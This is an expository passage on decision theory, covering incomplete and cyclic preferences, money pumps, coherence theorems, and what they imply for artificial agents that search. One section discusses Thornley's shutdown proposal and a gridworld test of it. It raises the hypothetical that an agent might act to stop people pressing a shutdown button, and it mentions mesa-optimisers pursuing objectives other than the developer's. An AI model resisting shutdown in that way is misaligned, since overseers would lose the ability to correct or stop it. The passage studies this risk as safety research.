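These answers avoid the loss, but they require the agent to coordinate its choices more than the original policy does. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent chooses between A and B or between A− and B. The agent plans to take B in the first case and A− in the second. Taking A in the first case and B in the second would be better, because the agent would still get B half the time but would get A instead of A− the other half. Remembering rejected options doesn't help, because in the second case the agent hasn't been offered A. To avoid the worse plan, it has to compare whole plans before the coin toss.

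### Whether the agent completes its preferences anyway

Three plans for the coin toss remain. The agent can take A on one outcome and A− on the other, A on one and B on the other, or B on both. These plans fit the complete rankings A > A− > B, A > B > A−, and B > A > A−, respectively. An observer who saw only the agent's choices could therefore describe them with a single score. Several commenters on Thornley's post similarly object that an agent that stays consistent with its past choices will look from outside as if it had complete preferences.

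Thornley replies that if an agent swaps A for B and then refuses A−, we learn only that it doesn't strictly prefer A or A− to B. We still don't know what it would do if A− and B were its only options. He accepts that the policy moves the agent towards complete preferences over time, but says the agent would have to face a wide enough range of options before its preferences became complete, which might take very long or never happen.

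Petersen distinguishes between what an agent chooses and what it has to choose. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water might walk towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off for the water. Wentworth objects that the agent still completes its preferences in effect, only at the start, because once it has picked a plan it behaves as if they were complete. If we could restart the agent many times, we could tell it apart from an agent with one fixed ranking, but in a single run the two may look the same.

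The coin toss assumes that the agent knows which situations might arise. Petersen also considers an agent that discovers choices it hadn't foreseen. Its freedom to choose among unranked options stays the same if these choices involve only options it already knew about, but new options may remove some of that freedom, though never all of it. When the options fall into classes, with every pair ranked within a class and no pair ranked across classes, the agent can still choose freely among the best options of the different classes.

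Many comparators don't divide options this way. Flat 3 is worse than both flat 1 and flat 2, so it would have to share a class with each of them, but flats 1 and 2 can't be ranked against each other, so they can't share a class. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the tenant's search, or most others that compare options on several criteria.

### Agents that accept being shut down

The debate matters in practice because Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they remain both useful and willing to be shut down. An agent that prefers to run for longer has a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley's agent would instead have preferences between courses of action of the same length, but none between courses of different lengths. If it also ranks every pair of the same length, the options fall into the classes that Petersen's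 guarantee requires.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a test of this idea by Cullen and colleagues. They trained agents in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares. Some squares held buttons that made the game last longer. The training reward encouraged the agents to vary the length of the game while performing well at whichever length they chose. The agents scored close to the maximum for both usefulness and neutrality, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each available length.

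Wentworth's objection applies here too. An agent that chooses freely between a plan in which someone shuts it down and one in which nobody does may then act to make its chosen plan succeed, which could include stopping people from pressing the button. Petersen replies that Thornley's full proposal adds further conditions to prevent this. Choosing game lengths at random in a gridworld is a much easier test than leaving the button alone when people might press it at any time. Thornley also acknowledges the unsolved problem that an agent with incomplete preferences may not object to completing them, and so might lose the property that makes it safe.

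## Whether inconsistent comparisons make an agent exploitable

A search that goes wrong once may do little harm, but an agent that keeps acting on the same comparisons can go wrong repeatedly. Other people may then be able to profit from its mistakes, as they could from the stamp collector's cycle.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a more natural cycle, set in 1955. A dean has offered a candidate a full professorship and has two other contracts on his desk:

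| Contract | Post | Salary | What she prefers it to | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 | B | More prestige for slightly less money |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 | C | More prestige for slightly less money |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 | A | Much more money |

The candidate holds contract A, and the dean hints that he accepts small gifts. She pays him $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

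Let A− be contract A with a payment deducted. A, C, B and A− beat one another in the same pattern as plans A, B, C and D in the earlier example, and the dean makes the offers in the order that leads a scan to return D. A searcher can therefore suffer this kind of loss without a trader if it comes across the options in an unlucky order.

### An agent that sees the offers coming

The candidate loses money because she treats each offer as if it were the last. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick's objection that someone who sees what is in store may refuse an offer and stop the pump. If the candidate knows all three offers in advance, she can work backwards from the last one:

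1. At the third offer, she would hold B and have paid $40. She would pay $20 more for A, because she prefers A to B.
2. At the second offer, accepting B therefore means ending up with A and $60 less. Refusing means keeping C for the $20 she has already paid. She prefers that, so she would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting therefore means getting C for $20, and refusing means keeping A. She prefers C, so she accepts.

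She has paid $20 for a contract that she prefers to her original one, which is an ordinary purchase.

Rabinowicz found in 1997 that a persistent trader can overcome this. Suppose the dean always makes three offers, repeats any offer that she refuses, and charges only for the return to A. If she accepts C and then refuses B, he will offer B again and she will take it. So her choice at the second offer is whether to end with A− or B, and she prefers A−. If she refuses C at the start, the two remaining offers will take her to B, which is worse than A−. She therefore accepts all three offers and pays. Dougherty (2014) gives the same example with an ice-cream seller in *A Deluxe Money Pump* and notes that refusing the first trade doesn't secure what the customer already has, because she might accept a later one.

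This reasoning requires the candidate to predict that she would choose sensibly even after making a mistake. Someone who has already made one mistake might well expect another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, raise this problem and give a shorter series of offers that avoids it. In the dean's case, he would first ask for $20 to sign contract A at once. If she refused, he would offer to replace A with B for free, and if she refused that too, he would offer C for free. She could keep A for nothing by refusing everything. The table starts with the last offer, as her reasoning does:

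| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | Accept |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, because she would accept the third offer | Accept |
| First: pay $20 to sign A now | A− | B, because she would accept the second offer | Pay |

She pays $20 for a contract she could have kept for free. This time she doesn't need to predict what she would do after a mistake. If refusing the first two offers were sensible, she would still be thinking clearly at the third and would take C, but then refusing B would have been a mistake. So refusing the second offer is never sensible, and the same reasoning rules out refusing the first.

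Three more offers at the start, with a further $20 off each contract, would raise her loss to $40. Gustafsson extends the series until the agent pays over a million dollars. The extension works only if becoming poorer does not change how the agent ranks the contracts.

### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson's argument assumes that the agent always takes the option she strictly prefers among those still open to her. An agent who sticks to a plan may not do this.

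To be exploited, the agent must also be willing to give up something for what she prefers. The dean couldn't exploit someone who refused to give up anything for a contract, however much she liked it. Gustafsson replies that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, and that what she gives up need not be money. It can be anything that makes the result definitely worse for her, such as a delay or a smaller office. This is plausible for people, who care about many things. But a comparator that only ranks a fixed list of building plans may have nothing to give up.

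The argument also assumes that only the options still open matter, not those the agent has passed up. The candidate might object that "A−, when I could have kept A for free" is a different and worse result than A− alone. If she ranks it below B, she will refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers that if every difference in history could count as a difference in the result, no series of choices would ever be inconsistent. He therefore allows only differences that a rational agent may care about, and he regards the lost chance to keep A as a sunk cost. He acknowledges that the argument then depends on a view about what agents may reasonably want, as well as on the form of the preferences.

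Finally, someone must be able to make the offers. They don't have to be likely, because Gustafsson is claiming that whether someone's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet, not that cyclic preferences usually do harm. A harder objection is that some cycles can't be turned into offers. Suppose a traveller prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Staying at home when Rome is the only alternative is not cowardly, so she may rank it differently from staying at home when the alternative is the mountains. Nobody can offer her a choice between the mountains and "home, when the only alternative is Rome". Gustafsson answers by describing the options in terms of what the traveller cares about, which is cowardice. If she would still choose the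 mountains over a stay at home that was not cowardly, a trader can offer her that choice.

Rabinowicz accepts that foresight does not protect agents with cyclic preferences, but he doubts that this makes them irrational. He compares such an agent with someone whose probabilities are inconsistent over time, whom a bookmaker can exploit only by persisting. He suggests that rationality applies to each action separately, so a series of rational actions may still end in an avoidable loss.

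Endless series of offers give some support to this doubt. In one such series, an agent receives a dollar for each offer she accepts and may stop whenever she likes, but if she never stops, she must return everything and pay a penalty. Whenever she stops, she could have had more by accepting one more offer, even if her preferences are consistent. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight won't accept every offer, because if she expected to accept all the later ones, she would refuse the first. She misses a gain but pays nothing. He therefore treats paying for something one could have kept for free as a sign of irrationality, but doesn't treat a missed gain as one.

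### Making a plan and keeping to it

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even at points where she would otherwise choose differently. If the candidate resolves to refuse all three offers, she keeps A and pays nothing. But she prefers C to A, so she has to act against that preference when she refuses the last offer.

No other plan avoids this problem:

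| Plan | Result | Preference it goes against |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | A− | None |
| Refuse once, then take B | B | A− over B, at the first offer |
| Refuse twice, then take C | C | B over C, at the second offer |
| Refuse everything | A | C over A, at the third offer |

The same is true of other cycles. Every option in a cycle loses to another, so an agent who settles on one of them must turn down something she prefers if anyone offers it.

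Gustafsson thinks such a choice is irrational. When the third offer comes, the candidate can no longer end up with A− or B, and she prefers C of the two contracts she can still have. She made the plan to avoid a worse result, which can no longer happen. A resolute agent can answer that she does better by keeping to the plan than by paying the dean. This is true of the whole series of choices, but it gives her a reason at the last offer only if she still cares about the series then.

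Gustafsson also considers three other ways an agent might avoid the conflict. If she revises her preferences when she adopts the plan, she no longer has a cycle, but anyone who defends her this way concedes that the original preferences were the problem. If she makes herself unable to accept later offers, she has used an option that was not in the dean's series, and the dean could make that option cost more than $20. She might instead value keeping to her plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson argues that a past decision is no reason to act once the reasons for it are gone.

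As in the debate over incomplete preferences, these replies concern what rationality requires, not what an agent can do. A designer could build an agent that commits to a plan and ignores later offers, but it would still need a way to choose the plan when the possible results form a cycle. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if some of its options are reasonable choices from the whole set, and vicious if none is. The uncovered set of the candidate's four possible results is A, B and C, since A covers A−. If uncovered options count as reasonable choices, her cycle is benign, and she can commit to any of the three contracts.

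Committing to a plan matters more than making one. Suppose the candidate faces the dean's original offers and, at each step, uses the uncovered set to compare all the results still available. She is permitted to choose B and may set out to get it. But once she has B, only B and A− remain, and she prefers A−. She ends up paying for A despite having ranked whole plans, because she ranked them again after some had become unavailable.

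A more cautious agent might avoid any choice that could lead to a result she wouldn't have picked from the full list. This would stop the candidate from paying to sign A, but Gustafsson describes another money pump that works on such agents. Suppose she has a lottery ticket that gives her A, B or C with equal chances. She knows that after the draw, the dean will offer to swap her contract for one she prefers, for $40, and that she will accept. She would still have an equal chance of each contract, but be $40 poorer. The dean offers not to propose the swap if she pays him $20 now. She pays, because this gives her the same chances for $20 less. Her caution doesn't prevent this, because paying $20 and paying $40 are both worse than keeping the original ticket for free, which she could have done by refusing both offers.

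### From no cycles to a utility function

Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only cycles of strict preference. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* goes further, suggesting that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering must be following a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy. It cites Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers being in San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis.

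The larger claim covers the coffee drinker but the smaller one does not, because her verdicts on the cups with 0, 60 and 120 grains of sugar fit no complete and transitive ordering but contain no cycle for a trader to exploit. Thornley objects that the theorems people cite for the larger claim do not state it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives the conditions under which an expected-utility function can represent an agent's preferences. It does not state that agents whose preferences cannot be represented this way will follow dominated strategies.

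Gustafsson tries to close the gap with further premises. One is that any small cost breaks a tie. Suppose the drinker would pay at least two cents to have the unsweetened cup instead of the 120-grain cup. Her preferences then include a cycle:

- She prefers the unsweetened cup for two cents to the 120-grain cup for free, because she can taste the difference.
- She prefers the 120-grain cup for free to the 60-grain cup for one cent, because the two tie on taste and the first is cheaper.
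- She prefers the 60-grain cup for one cent to the unsweetened cup for two cents, for the same reason.

Gustafsson concedes that this premise is a special case of transitivity, so it assumes part of what he wants to prove. Someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston may remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar. He replies that such a tie behaves like an unranked pair, and he applies his money pump against incomplete preferences to it. The strength of this reply therefore depends on the case against policies like Thornley's.

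His other route uses lotteries and does not assume that small costs break ties. Someone will draw a ball, and each ticket gives the drinker a cup that depends on its colour:

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 grains | 120 grains | 60 grains |
| 2 | 120 grains | 60 grains | 0 grains |
| 3 | 60 grains | 0 grains | 120 grains |

Ticket 1 gives her a better cup than ticket 2 if the ball is red, and an equally good one otherwise. Similarly, ticket 2 gives a better cup than ticket 3 only if the ball is green, and ticket 3 gives a better cup than ticket 1 only if it is blue. Gustafsson assumes that she should prefer a ticket that is never worse than another and sometimes better, so her preferences form a cycle.

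If the three colours are equally likely, every ticket gives her a one-third chance of each cup, so she could reasonably say that she is indifferent among the three tickets. For someone with transitive preferences, comparing tickets by these chances never conflicts with the premise. A defender of her ties could therefore give up the premise, even though it sounds hard to deny.

To maximise expected utility, an agent also has to satisfy Independence and continuity. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These preferences violate Independence, because the second choice is the same as the first except that both options have a one-in-three chance of being cancelled. Many people still find the preferences natural, since only the first choice includes a certain win.

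A trader can exploit this with the same method as before. The agent has a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning a place in the coin toss, so it gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million. If she wins the place, the trader will offer her $1 million for it. She knows she would accept, which would turn her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers her original chance, so she pays the trader a dollar now to cancel the offer. She could have kept the original chance for free by resolving to refuse.

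Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B. Someone who would accept no risk of death, however small, to get two candy bars instead of one violates it. Gustafsson admits that his argument against such preferences is only almost a money pump. A trader can charge the person a fixed amount to remove a risk as close to zero as the trader likes, but the person still gets that small reduction in risk in return.

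| Requirement | Main premises Gustafsson adds to the pump against cycles |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent avoids risking a worse result when there is no chance of a better one |
| Transitivity | Completeness, and either small costs break ties or a ticket that is never worse and sometimes better is preferable |
| Independence | Completeness, transitivity, and a rule that lowering the value of a prize makes a lottery worse |
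| Continuity | The earlier requirements, and a principle against paying a fixed amount for almost nothing |

A simpler money pump is enough for direct reversals of Independence, like the coin-toss example. The premises in the table cover the remaining cases, including ties. Someone can therefore accept the argument against cycles and still reject expected utility. That argument doesn't even establish that strict preference is transitive, which matters for a scan of a finite list.

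### A theorem without a trader

Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) reaches a conclusion about consistency without trades or payments. An agent moves through states, and its current state and action fully determine the next one. Its policy, which may depend on the time, selects an action in each state. Only the state at a fixed final time has value.

The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only if all the final values are equal. Suppose a robot can move between any two of three rooms each minute, and only its final room matters. If the robot's policy is to always stay where it is, the policy can be optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as the hall, because the robot stays in the kitchen when it could go to the hall. The hall must also be at least as good as the kitchen, because the robot stays there too. The same applies to the third room, so all three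 rooms must be equally good.

The general proof works backwards from the final time, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state that the agent can reach from it. If a policy sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A at the same time step, it can be optimal only if A and B have equal values, which means the final states they lead to must also have equal values. If chains of these equalities connect all the final states, then all the final states must have the same value. Otherwise, one can group the connected states, order the groups to fit the remaining choices, and use their positions as values. For this ordering to be possible, a cycle must also count as an inconsistency, because choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X forces all three values to be equal.

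Wentworth assigns value only to final states. If an observer could also reward earlier steps, the theorem would rule out no policy, because any policy is optimal under rewards for whatever the agent does. He concludes that consistency constrains an agent mainly when it acts to bring about distant results. He also warns that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about its current state.

The theorem excludes a policy only if its inconsistent choices connect all the final states. Suppose there are 1,000 final states, and a policy always avoids one of them when it can but chooses among the other 999 in cycles. The policy is optimal if the avoided state has value 0 and the others have value 1. The theorem also doesn't show that an excluded policy loses anything. The robot that stays in its room pays no one, and it may have no preference among the rooms.

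It also matters that a final state does not record how the agent reached it. If it did, an observer could assign higher values to final states reached with fewer departures from the agent's policy. Every policy would be optimal under values assigned this way, and the values would differ between some final states whenever the agent had a real choice. Wentworth avoids this by limiting what a state contains, much as Gustafsson does by limiting what an agent may care about.

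### Whether a cycle can be rational

Some philosophers think that certain cycles are reasonable even if they make an agent exploitable. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, describes Fred, who is choosing between a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 and a saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He likes the spaghetti better than the pizza and the saltimbocca better still. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but a difference of $4 does. Baumann gives each dish an advantage over another in taste and in money, and adds the two:

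| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

The taste advantages add up to zero around the cycle, as they would if each dish had its own score for taste. The money advantages add up to 0.797, so the cycle comes entirely from how Fred treats money. If Fred valued saving $4 only twice as much as saving $2, the $4 saving would be worth 0.002 and he would prefer the saltimbocca to the pizza.

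Baumann argues that nothing is wrong with Fred, because it is normal for people to have several criteria and to treat large differences as more than the sum of small ones. But he thinks only a mistake could explain the cycle in the preferences of a man who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana.

One answer is that Fred should give each dish an overall score and compare the scores. Baumann replies that options have no value on their own, only in comparison with others. Peter Fishburn's theory, which assigns numbers to pairs instead of single options, shows that this position is mathematically workable. But the theory doesn't explain why Fred should ignore $2 each time. If he goes from the pizza to the spaghetti and then to the saltimbocca, he spends the same extra $4 that he refuses to spend all at once.

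The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that cycles can occur in what is better, not only in what people prefer. As Baumann describes it, the argument uses a long series of pains that begins with three days of severe torture. Each later pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts much longer, which seems to make it worse. The series ends with a hangnail that hurts for a very long time, and this seems better than the torture. Temkin thinks the relevant criteria and their weights may change from one pair to the next. Baumann finds this defence weaker than his own, because it is no surprise that transitivity fails if the rules change between comparisons. He also doubts that anyone can weigh intensity against duration as precisely as the argument requires.

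One of Baumann's replies to the money pump is that a rational person would refuse the deal once she saw what was going on. This reply fails against the shorter series of offers, because the candidate sees everything in advance and still prefers paying to what would happen if she refused. A stronger reply is that many people accept the coffee drinker's ties as reasonable, although a trader can exploit them as easily as a cycle, since he needs only a few cents to turn them into one. Anyone who finds her ties harmless therefore has a reason to doubt that being exploitable always means being irrational.

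His last reply is that even if Fred is irrational in some sense, Fred can't help it and isn't to blame, because his preferences follow from the situation and from reasonable tastes. This may excuse Fred's preferences, but it doesn't help him decide where to eat. He could settle on the spaghetti and stop comparing. That would protect him from being sold one lunch after another, but he would have to walk past the trattoria he prefers.

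## What this means for models of agents that search

Researchers who study artificial agents want to know whether those agents will have consistent preferences, whether or not they should. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. Much of the later discussion starts from this definition.

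The definition depends on how a system works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search, though the person who designed it was one. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about trained models that are themselves optimisers, which they call mesa-optimisers. Training selects a model for doing well on the developer's objective, but the model may search using a different one.

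### Whether a comparator counts as an objective

Someone who finds the heaviest rock with a balance has no function that gives a rock a value, so a literal reading of the definition excludes that search. For other comparators, whether the definition covers the search depends on how the comparator works internally. A trained model that compares two drafts by scoring each and reporting which score is higher does represent an objective function. A filmgoer who compares seats by row and then by column uses no scores, although an observer could number the seats to match the filmgoer's choices. No scores could match the majority rule on plans A, B, C and D. A scan works the same way with all of these comparators.

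Hubinger and colleagues also describe a mesa-optimiser's objective more loosely, as whatever criterion it uses to select between outputs, and the majority rule is such a criterion. But they want the objective to help predict what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions, which a cyclic comparator can't do alone. In their example, a model learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it encounters a blue door.

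A cyclic comparator can also make a system behave unexpectedly. Suppose that during training the system always thinks of the four plans in the order C, B, A, D. A scan then returns A every time, and the developer concludes that the system is looking for A. If the system later thinks of the plans in the order A, B, C, D, the scan returns D, although the comparator hasn't changed. Even a developer who understood the comparator perfectly would need to know the order in which the system thinks of its options to predict its choice.

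An observer could instead try to infer an objective from behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call the result of doing this ideally the behavioural objective, and note that almost anything has one, even a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap. The behavioural objective of scans with the majority rule is hardly more useful, because if only the final plan has value, all the choices can be optimal only if the four plans are equally good.

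In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They find this reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If searching with a comparator counts as search, the four plans show that search isn't sufficient. The literal definition excludes this counterexample only because it requires an objective function from the start.

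### Other definitions of search

In *Selection vs Control*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski objects that the definition leaves out a kind of optimisation. A selection process can try any option in a space and get feedback on each, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and can't go back to try another. It may steer very effectively without representing its target. Many systems combine the two. A chess program can't take back a move during a game, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations.

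In Demski's typical selection process, the quality of an option doesn't depend on what the process tried before. Search with a consistent comparator fits this description, but search with a cyclic one fits less well. Suppose the comparator prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Plan C is then an improvement if the searcher's current plan is B, but worse if it is A, so the feedback on C depends on earlier choices, as it often does in control.

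Demski also classes the slot-machine problem as control, because the result of every try counts. By that standard, a dueling-bandits learner is solving a control problem if it tries to minimise regret, but doing selection if it only has to name the winner at the end.

*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) quotes Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system, which refers only to behaviour. An optimising system is a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition requires neither scores nor consistent comparisons. If a searcher keeps comparing the held option with random challengers, the held option eventually enters the top cycle and never leaves it. The process therefore has a small target if the top cycle is small, but no meaningful target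 if the top cycle contains every option.

NicholasKees and janus focus more on what happens inside a system. They describe search as narrowing a large space of candidates to a single solution that meets some criteria, and they stress that the process need not list the candidates. For example, a chess player may search for threats instead of moves, because any good plan has to deal with those threats. They suggest looking inside neural networks for a separate part that holds the target, since a general-purpose search must be able to take different targets as input.

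A comparator can be the replaceable part that sets what a search looks for. Someone who finds the heaviest rock by comparing two at a time on a balance and keeping the heavier can find the lightest by keeping the lighter instead. A comparator can also be replaced in this way when it is cyclic, meaning that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Finding a replaceable target inside a network would therefore not prove that the network has a consistent objective.

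### Measuring optimisation with an ordering

In *Optimization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a measure of optimisation power that needs an ordering of outcomes but no scores. The power, in bits, is the number of times one would have to halve the set of possible outcomes to get down to the share that are at least as good as the one the process reached. A process that reaches the best of 1,000 options exerts about 10 bits of power, and one that reaches the best of a million exerts about 20.

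The measure gives these results for the majority rule:

| Plan reached | Plans at least as good | Share | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| B | B, C | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| C | A, C, D | 3/4 | 0.42 bits |
| D | A, B, D | 3/4 | 0.42 bits |

In a scan in the order A, B, C, D, each plan beats the one before it, so the scan switches every time. But the power of the held plan stays at 1 bit in the switch from A to B, falls by more than half to 0.42 bits at C, and stays there at D.

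If the ranking were consistent, the sets in the second column would be nested, with a better plan's smaller set inside the set of any worse plan. For example, the first criterion alone ranks the plans B, A, D, C. Their sets are {B}, {B, A}, {B, A, D} and {B, A, D, C}, which give 2, 1, 0.42 and 0 bits. The majority rule breaks the nesting. Under that rule C is at least as good as B, so any plan at least as good as C should also be at least as good as B, but A and D are at least as good as C and not as good as B.

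If the comparator never declares a tie, the number of options at least as good as a given one equals the total number of options minus that option's wins. Yudkowsky's measure then ranks options exactly as Copeland's rule does, so near-copies can change its results too. Without D, the other three plans would each get 0.58 bits.

Yudkowsky says that one can't interpret a system with an inconsistent ranking as optimising while it goes through its cycles. In his example from evolution, one variant of a gene may displace a second, the second a third, and the third the first. He is right about what happens within the cycle, but the system may have done a lot of optimising before it got there. Suppose three of 1,000 options form a cycle and each beats the other 997. For each of the three, only that option and the one that beats it are at least as good, so reaching it takes about 9 bits of optimisation.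 If the comparator instead decided every pair by a coin toss, each option would beat about half the others, and reaching it would take about 1 bit. Even reaching the option with the most wins would usually take only about 1.2 bits.

Some apparent cycles also disappear when one describes the options more fully. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines a jailer who returns every few hours to offer food, water or a good book. A prisoner who picks something different each time may have consistent preferences, since a meal is worth less to someone who has just eaten.

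Unranked pairs cause a different problem. The tenant who compared four flats on rent and commute had three that no other flat beat. For each of these, the only flat at least as good is itself, so each gets the maximum of 2 bits. But a tenant who picked at random would get an unbeaten flat three times out of four, which hardly justifies 2 bits. One could instead count the flats that are *not worse* than the chosen one, but then flat 4 gets no bits, because it beats none of the others. With a complete comparator, the two counts are the same.

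### What an observer can learn from choices

Economists have studied search as a procedure for choosing, and asked what an observer can learn about the searcher from the choices. The answer depends on how much of the search the observer can see.

Final choices alone may reveal almost nothing about whether a searcher has a fixed ranking. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, show that any pattern of final choices could come from a searcher who has a fixed ranking but sometimes stops too early. Someone who takes *x* when *y* is available, and on another occasion takes *y* when *x* is available, may not have noticed *x* the second time.

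*Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) uses a record of provisional choices, meaning what the searcher would have taken at each moment if forced to stop. When she switches from *x* to *y*, she knows about both, so the switch shows that she prefers *y*. Holding two options at once shows that she ranks them equally. The record fits a search with a fixed ranking exactly when these inferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

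A searcher can fail this test in two scans of the four plans. In the order A, B, C, D, she switches from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, which is consistent with a ranking that puts D on top. In the order D, C, B, A, she keeps D when she sees C and then switches to B. She has now chosen B over D, D over C and C over B, which is a cycle. Someone who saw only her final choices, D and then B, could explain them by saying she overlooked B the first time. A single scan could not have revealed the cycle, because the searcher never returns to an option she has dropped.

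Rubinstein and Salant consider an observer who sees many final choices but not the order in which the searcher considered the options. They call their version of path independence *partition independence*. If the options come in random order, a procedure has this property exactly when removing an option never lowers another option's chance of winning.

Scans of the four plans violate this. In a random order, B wins 42% of the time. Removing D, which B beats, lowers B's chance to 33%, because whichever of the other three plans comes last then always wins. An observer could therefore detect the inconsistency from how often each plan wins, provided that the searcher looks at every option.

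Masatlioglu and Nakajima (2013), in *Choice by iterative search*, model a consumer who, as in a local search, considers only some of the available options at each stage. They illustrate how to identify both the consumer's search path and preferences from choices.

*Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) shows that a chooser can have a perfectly consistent comparator without maximising anything. Suppose a diner always orders the middle-priced of three wines. He orders the £15 wine when the prices are £10, £15 and £20, but the £20 wine when they are £15, £20 and £25. No score for the wines can fit both choices, although his comparisons of price are complete and transitive. People often choose compromise options in this way.

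An observer can still learn to predict the diner without knowing the prices or his rule:

1. Offer any three wines, remove the one he orders, and replace it with a new one. Continue until there are no new wines left.
2. The two wines that remain after his last order are the cheapest and the dearest on the list, which he never orders from any three.
3. Offer one of these with any two other wines. If it is the dearest, he orders the dearer of the other two, and if it is the cheapest, he orders the cheaper. Either way, his order compares the two.
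4. Use these comparisons to sort the remaining wines.

For 1,000 wines this takes fewer than 10,000 questions, and the observer can then predict his choice from any of about 166 million sets of three. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that on the order of *n* log *n* questions are enough for any rule that picks a fixed position from sets of a fixed size. The observer can't tell which end of the order is expensive, but the predictions are still correct because the middle wine of any three is the same from either end.

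### Comparing risks

A ranking of outcomes is often not enough to choose between options when some have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a wedding guest would rather arrive on time than an hour late, and an hour late than not at all. A slow train is certain to get her there an hour late. A fast train with a tight connection gives her a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of missing the wedding. Her ranking fits values of 2, 1 and 0 for the three outcomes, which make the fast train better on average, by 1.8 to 1. It also fits values of 100, 99 and 0, which make the slow train better, by 99 to 90.

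The ranking is enough to decide some cases. For example, a connection that works 95% of the time is better than one that works 90% of the time if the outcomes are otherwise the same. She could also take whichever train is more likely to give the better outcome, a rule that requires only the ranking and probabilities. But she would then take the fast train whenever the connection was more likely than not to work, however much she minded missing the wedding, and the rule can produce cycles like those of Efron's dice.

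Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to obtain the missing numbers from comparisons, if the comparator can compare lotteries as well as outcomes. Suppose arriving on time is worth 1 and missing the wedding is worth 0. We can ask the guest whether she would take the fast train if the connection worked half the time, then raise or lower the chance after each answer until she has no preference between the two trains. If that happens at 96%, arriving an hour late is worth 0.96, and she should take the slow train when the chance is 90%. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten answers determine the value to within 0.001.

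These numbers predict her other choices between risks only if her comparisons of lotteries meet the conditions for expected utility. They carry more information than an ordinal score, since only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. But not every comparator can supply them. A balance, for example, can't weigh a coin toss between two rocks. Yudkowsky's measure has the same limitation, and he notes that judging a mind by uncertain outcomes requires a utility function, not just a ranking.

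### Deciding when to stop

Magnitudes also matter when searching has a cost. In the standard model, each option costs *c* to examine, its value *X* comes from a known distribution, and the searcher can go back to earlier options. The best policy is to stop at the first option worth at least *R*, where the expected gain from examining one more is equal to its cost:

E[max(*X* − *R*, 0)] = *c*.

Suppose the values follow an exponential distribution with an average of $4, so small prizes are common and large ones rare. If each look costs 50 cents, *R* is $8.32 and one option in eight is good enough. If all the prizes double, their order stays the same, so every comparison has the same result. But only one option in 16 is now good enough, and the searcher should expect to look about twice as long. A rule that uses only comparisons between the prizes can't make this adjustment.

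The economist Martin Weitzman extended the model in 1979 to options that differ in cost and in what they might be worth. Each option gets its own reservation value from the same equation. The searcher examines the options in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best value found so far is at least as high as every remaining reservation value. Magnitudes therefore determine both the order of the search and when it stops.

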